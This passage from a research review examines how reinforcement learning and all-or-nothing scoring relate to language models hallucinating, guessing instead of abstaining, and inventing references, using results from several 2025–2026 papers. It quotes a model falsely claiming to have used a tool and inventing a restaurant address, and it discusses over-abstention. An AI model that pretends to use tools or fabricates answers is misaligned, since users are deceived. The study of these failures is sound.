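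The third theorem is about a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question. The model never earns a reward, so the average movement is zero and training doesn't push it toward a different answer. The theorem is correct and can explain why an error persists through training, but not why the model began making the error or why errors would become more common. The same argument applies to a model that always says "I don't know", since it would also earn no reward. To explain why guesses replace abstentions, a theory has to start with a model that sometimes guesses and sometimes abstains, and compare the rewards for each.

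### The same training with and without thinking

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, came closer to separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of thinking. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve the same problems by calling tools (programs that look something up or carry out an action), with the same reward and settings. One copy had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

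The researchers then gave the models 296 requests that required a tool they didn't have. In one version, the models had no tools, and in the other they had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The original model already made things up. When a user told it to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, it replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

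| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

With no tools available, training without thinking raised the rate by about 7 points, while training with thinking raised it by 55. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is more closely associated with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. The increase is unlikely to come from general damage to the model's ability to follow instructions, because its scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than three points.

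Although the settings were matched, the comparison is not quite clean, because the copy that thought also learned its task much better. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other copy. The task was to use tools, so learning it better might also make a model readier to use tools that don't exist. Comparing the two copies at the same reward would help to settle this. The published rates also don't show whether the copy trained with thinking would still invent tools if it had to answer without thinking, so the effect could come from the text it generates while thinking or from how training changed its parameters.

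The same model's hallucination rates on the tool test rose steadily even when Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it on school mathematics problems, without tools.

The increase is usually much smaller in models that companies have released. With no tools available, the rate rose from 1.0% in the standard version of Kimi K2 to 4.4% in the thinking version, from 3.7% to 6.1% in Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, and from 10.8% in DeepSeek's V3 to 17.6% in its R1. The smallest of these newer pairs was an exception, with a rise from 3.4% to 29.4%. The rate rose in every pair, but a rate of 90% seems to result from narrow training on a small model.

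This matters for references because a request for papers is, in effect, a request to look something up, which a model without search can't do. If its training has taught it to solve such problems with a tool, it may write as though it had used one, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it described news reports about a bond it couldn't have looked up. *ResearchMath-14K* proposed a similar cause for the large number of references in newer models' answers.

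But Yin and colleagues removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, so their experiment does not test recall. The right response was always for the model to say that it lacked the tool, and any direct answer counted as a hallucination. A model asked for papers on a topic may remember some, so training that improved its recall could reduce the number it invents, but this experiment would not detect that improvement.

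When the researchers told the model trained with thinking not to use any tool they hadn't provided, its hallucination rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%, so forbidding invented references in the prompt may also have little effect. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest replies reduced the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on the original task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Questions that have answers

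Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted reasoning models by how their developers had trained them. They then compared each with a related non-reasoning model on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of easier trivia questions. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
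| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Supervised only (distilled) | LLaMA-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
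| Supervised only (distilled) | LLaMA-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with the full sequence of training did better than their counterparts on both tests, while the partial sequences mostly made models worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that full training tends to reduce hallucination. However, they measured accuracy, which can rise along with the number of false answers, as it did for o3 on PersonQA. One of the four comparisons is between Qwen3-32B with thinking on and with thinking off, so both versions had already gone through reinforcement learning.

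Yao and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with Li and Ng's, although both groups tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1. R1 did better than V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' tests but worse on all three of Li and Ng's. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between the tests, since a model can become better at recalling trivia answers and worse at resisting popular misconceptions.

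Yao and colleagues found some evidence that forgetting does not explain the collapse of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero on easy trivia, although it looks like forgetting. DeepMath-Zero, another model trained with reinforcement learning alone, lost 20 points on TriviaQA even though the training changed its parameters by less than 1/250 of the average change in the GLM model that improved. DeepMath-Zero failed some questions because it never finished answering. When someone asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* had said about fear, it repeated the same supposed quotation until it reached its length limit. Such repetition appeared in 17.8% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for the larger GLM model, so it explains only a small part of the difference.

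They also measured calibration on TriviaQA, asking each question ten times and taking how often the model gave its most common answer as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in the GLM model but grew from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone. After that training, the consistency of DeepMath-Zero's answers was a poorer guide to whether they were true.

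Supervised training beforehand does not always prevent reinforcement learning from doing harm. In models that answer questions about images, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found the reverse order. The original model did best on four tests of perception, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and the model trained with both methods did worst.

The subject of the training questions seems to matter too. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small chat models on factual questions. The models answered without thinking first and received a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers removed any test question that asked for a fact covered in the training set. On questions from real Google searches, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen. These models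 had already had supervised training as assistants, which may also help explain why they improved while DeepMath-Zero got worse.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar gain with thinking on. After reinforcement learning on trivia questions, gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful traces raised the score only to 63.8%. Reinforcement learning didn't make the model's reasoning noticeably better, and in many of the cases where it helped, the model wrote the correct answer earlier in its trace. The gain was 27 points on a stricter measure that required the exact expected wording, but most of that probably came from learning to give a short answer in the right form.

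### What happens with rare facts

SimpleQA was the exception in both experiments. gpt-oss-20b rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other experiment, Llama fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, Qwen fell slightly and OLMo rose slightly.

Yang and colleagues have a good explanation for this, which is that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to choose answers they already gave occasionally. Before training, each model answered every question 128 times. Where the greedy answer (the one a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word) was wrong but the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 attempts, training fixed the greedy answer about 52% of the time. Where the right answer had never appeared, training fixed it only 6% to 13% of the time. Given 256 attempts at a question, the untrained models could usually produce the facts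 that training seemed to have added.

The details of an obscure reference are likely to fall in this last group. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each of eight authors right, it would produce the complete list about once in 256 attempts. A developer who rewarded only complete, correct references would rarely have one to reward. Training on easier facts could still teach the model to always give an answer, even when asked for an obscure reference. Neither experiment reports abstentions, so they can't show whether this happened.

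*Better Call Reward*, which rewarded legal citations, shows that reinforcement learning can make a model cite more, but it does not show how many of the added citations are false. The last two Tülu 3 checkpoints, like Olmo 3's, would allow a direct test of references before and after reinforcement learning.

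## Does scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know" produce the guesses?

If reinforcement learning does make models answer too readily, one likely reason is the way developers score answers. A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues built much of their 2025 paper around this point, comparing language models to students who bluff on an exam because a blank earns nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to show that it explains what real models do. Several groups have now tested this fairly by training the same model under different rewards.

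### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under 0/1 scoring, where a correct answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0, giving that answer scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever p is above zero. This is true even of guessing a birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

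A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. Some human exams also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

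Suppose a model remembers a reference's topic, first author and rough date, and its best attempt at the full reference has a 5% chance of being right. Under 0/1 scoring, the attempt scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so the model does better by guessing. Over 100 such requests, a model that always guesses would give an average of 5 correct references and 95 wrong ones. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the attempt scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 on average and the model should abstain. Any penalty above 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, would make abstaining the better choice.

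The model could also give the title and first author and mark the rest as unknown. All-or-nothing grading gives no credit for that either, so it favors inventing coauthors as well as whole papers.

### Benchmarks and training rewards

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

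A benchmark affects models indirectly, by influencing which data, methods and versions a developer keeps. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess. A training reward, by contrast, directly changes a model's parameters. Santosh Vempala, presenting that work in a talk, extended the argument to post-training but described the work as "entirely theoretical".

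The training experiments below all use a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same question and makes the above-average attempts more likely. In a made-up example of how this could replace abstentions with guesses, a model tries a question eight times, giving one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions.

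| Reward | Average for the four answers | Average for the four abstentions | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.25 | 0 | Answering |
| 1 if right, 0 if abstaining, −1 if wrong | −0.5 | 0 | Abstaining |

The 0/1 reward makes each wrong answer and each abstention less likely. But one correct answer raises the average reward for answering, so the model learns to answer rather than abstain.

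Under 0/1 scoring, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that contains no right one. If each guess at the half-remembered reference has a 5% chance of being right, a group of eight guesses will all fail about two thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The model would therefore have to learn to guess on questions where guesses sometimes succeed, and then do the same for references it has little or no chance of getting right.

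### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show how much the scoring rule matters. The scores below come from OpenAI's percentages and give one point for each right answer in a hundred questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
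| Score with a penalty of 0.04 per error | 21 | 21 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.1 per error | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone. With a penalty of L per error, the two models' scores are equal when 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true figure could be between about 0.02 and 0.06. Someone who thinks a false answer is at least a tenth as harmful as a true one is helpful should prefer the newer model. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than the newer model and got two more right, a net success rate of about 4% for the additional answers, close to that of the half-remembered reference. With a penalty of 1, both models would score lower than a program that always says "I don't know".

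The comparison doesn't show that accuracy scoring made o4-mini guess, since OpenAI changed many things between the two models. If anything, it shows that developers can resist the incentive, because OpenAI released the newer model even though its accuracy was slightly lower. But the difference was smaller than the roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions that OpenAI estimates are flawed.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the paper, adds an experiment in which the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt. GPT-5-mini then became more accurate than o4-mini, so it had previously abstained on some questions it could answer.

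The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right | Right, with the check | Wrong | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
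| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how often developers have rejected such a method for that reason.

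Stating the penalty in the prompt helped, but not enough. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question when the prompt stated the penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### One model, two rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the effect of the reward directly. (This is a different Wei from the one who led the SimpleQA paper.) They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on factual questions. The two-way reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". This kind of training compares rewards within a group, so scores of 1 and −1 are equivalent to 1 and 0. The three-way reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

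These are the closed-book results, averaged over four sets of questions. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
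| Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention and raised the share of wrong answers by about 10 percentage points. The models answered more questions, about as reliably as before. OpenAI explained o3's results on PersonQA in much the same way. With the three-way reward, both models gave far fewer wrong answers and their answers were more reliable, so they had learned something about which questions to decline. Llama lost about one right answer per hundred questions and Qwen about four.

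Wei and colleagues also tested questions that almost no version of the model could answer, this time with retrieved documents. The version with the two-way reward gave a wrong answer to nearly all of them. The version with the three-way reward was wrong on 15.5% and abstained on the rest. This fits the idea that a model learns a general habit of answering and applies it even when a guess is very unlikely to be right.

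Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, went further and rewarded refusals. A right answer earned 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Under these scores alone, answering earns more on average than refusing only if p, the chance of being right, is above two thirds. The model also earned rewards if a knowledge base supported the facts in its thinking, and if it used the required format.

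They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, a drop of 20.3 percentage points that the paper reports as a 20.3% reduction, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. These figures imply that the model got 5 of the 300 questions right both before and after training, but gave 61 fewer wrong answers afterward.

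The researchers then changed the reward for refusing from 1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer. The improvement disappeared. The model answered 78.7% of the SimpleQA questions wrong and refused 20.3%, almost exactly as before training. On a Chinese version of the test, wrong answers rose from 68.3% before training to 84.3%. They had fallen to 58.3% when refusals earned a point. With the −1 reward, the model refused more often early in training, then less often as it learned to guess. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the reward for "I don't know" matters.

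Checking the facts in the model's thinking contributed less. Without that part of the reward, wrong answers on SimpleQA still fell to 60.7%. Even with the full method, the model answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly and gave 173 false answers out of 300.

### What 0/1 training does to stated confidence

A model can also express doubt by giving an answer and saying that it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested how 0/1 training affects the confidence a model states. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. One version had an ordinary 0/1 reward. The other had to state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earned:

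reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model does best on average by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance p of being right, which scores p². For the half-remembered reference, stating the true 5% chance scores 0.0025 on average, while claiming 90% scores about −0.72. The reward therefore encourages the model to state its confidence honestly, but because p² is never negative, it doesn't discourage the model from giving the reference.

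The researchers measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The six other tests included SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
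| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered calibration error on the trained task and raised it elsewhere. The improvement on the trained task probably came from the model being right more often, without its stated confidence reflecting its uncertainty any better. Its accuracy there (0.63) and its calibration error (0.37) add up to 1, as we would expect from a model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. The same is true of the other tests.

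The original model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and after 0/1 training it was no better than chance. The training thus seems to have made an already overconfident model slightly more overconfident.

Asking the 0/1-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on the other tests only a little, from 0.46 to 0.39. Changing the reward helped more in this experiment. The version trained to state its confidence had an error of 0.26 even without the extra reasoning.

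### Knowing that a question is unanswerable and answering anyway

The scoring argument assumes that a model has some sense of when it is guessing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found evidence of this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before generating its first token, a model scores every possible token. The researchers compared the highest score for a token that would begin an abstention with the highest score for any other token. The difference correctly predicted, 97.6% of the time, whether the model would answer.

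In every model, this difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, but on average it favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. In a typical model, the researchers traced the decision to about 5% of the components. The components that favored abstaining acted in later layers than those that favored answering, and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small separate program that read these components' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

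We would expect this if training had rewarded models for answering whether or not they had the information needed. But Nguyen and colleagues studied finished models, so they can't say whether reinforcement learning, earlier fine-tuning or pretraining produced the imbalance. Their questions either had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the answer, so they differ from requests for a real but obscure paper.

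Some errors involve no doubt, and a model that is sure of a wrong answer will give it however large the penalty. Hu and colleagues describe someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182. Models may also be sure of references that blend two famous papers, such as the one GPT-4.1 gave for generative adversarial networks. A penalty would prevent those only if training also taught the model that its memory was unreliable.

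### From mathematics to citations

Reasoning models do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but learning to always answer a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily make a model invent references.

Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over. Shi and colleagues found that adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training made models decline unanswerable factual questions as well. Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested their stated confidence on five other sets of questions, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Calibration error was 0.45 before training, 0.49 after 0/1 training and 0.25 after training with the confidence reward. The benefit of the confidence reward carried over well, but the harm from 0/1 training was small.

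Wei and colleagues found a benefit in the opposite direction. After training on factual questions with the three-way reward, a model gave wrong answers to 12.7% of school mathematics problems in a test set, down from 16.3%. None of these groups asked their models for references, so the size of any effect on citations is unknown.

### Models guessed before they had reasoning training

Kalai and Vempala described references to nonexistent articles as a critical problem in November 2023, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. The 0/1 rewards used to train reasoning models can't have caused those invented references.

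Defenders of the scoring argument can reply that benchmarks already favored guessing, and that earlier kinds of training may have too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a model trained on their preferences learns to sound sure. The experiments give mixed support. When Ren and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers by DeepSeek-R1, its wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 78% to 88%. But in Wei and colleagues' closed-book tests, reinforcement learning from human feedback barely changed how often Qwen abstained, and it raised Llama's abstentions from 14.8% to 21.5% of questions.

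In Wei and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning made models guess more than either reward did. After learning to imitate correct answers, Llama was wrong on 75.2% of the closed-book questions and never abstained, compared with 63.3% wrong for the version trained with the two-way reward. This kind of fine-tuning uses no reward. Every training example gave an answer, even when the model didn't know it, so the model learned to always answer. Models can therefore learn to guess from 0/1 rewards, but they can also learn to do so without reinforcement learning.

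### The cost of abstaining

A model that abstains too much is also a poor source of references. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, declined about half the requests in the biomedical test and gave far fewer real papers than its predecessor. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and measured what Llama gained and lost when it was given retrieved documents. The threshold and the share of right answers in this table are calculated.

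| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if p is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and about one right answer per hundred questions. Raising it again, to 0.5, removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. That may suit a lawyer checking precedents, but probably not someone who wants a few leads to look up.

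Teaching abstention by example can have much worse results. Wei and colleagues also tested a method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. On the school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

A model may also learn to refuse more often without learning when to refuse. Ren and colleagues trained a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B, and sampled five answers to each question on the Chinese test. Wrong answers fell from 57.9% to 28.4%, but right answers also fell, from about 7.1% to 3.3%. Roughly nine in ten of the answers it gave were wrong both before and after training, so a user would have no more reason to trust an answer from the trained model.

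Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, also withheld some right answers when it wasn't told to guess. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 37% when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. Guessing would also have led it to give more wrong answers.

### Tuning a model to one penalty

Developers could also tune a model to the penalty in a popular test. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If developers trained for that threshold, the model might still give a lawyer a case that had a 40% chance of being false.

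To prevent this, Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer with each question and testing models at several penalty levels, so that a model has to adjust its caution to the penalty instead of learning one fixed level. But they acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess when someone simply asks for a paper.

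If a model is rewarded for stating its confidence accurately, nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. The model could give a reference, say it has a 5% chance of being right, and let the user decide whether to look for it. But that number would have to be accurate, and even the model that Damani and colleagues trained for this had an average calibration error of 21 percentage points on tests outside its training task.
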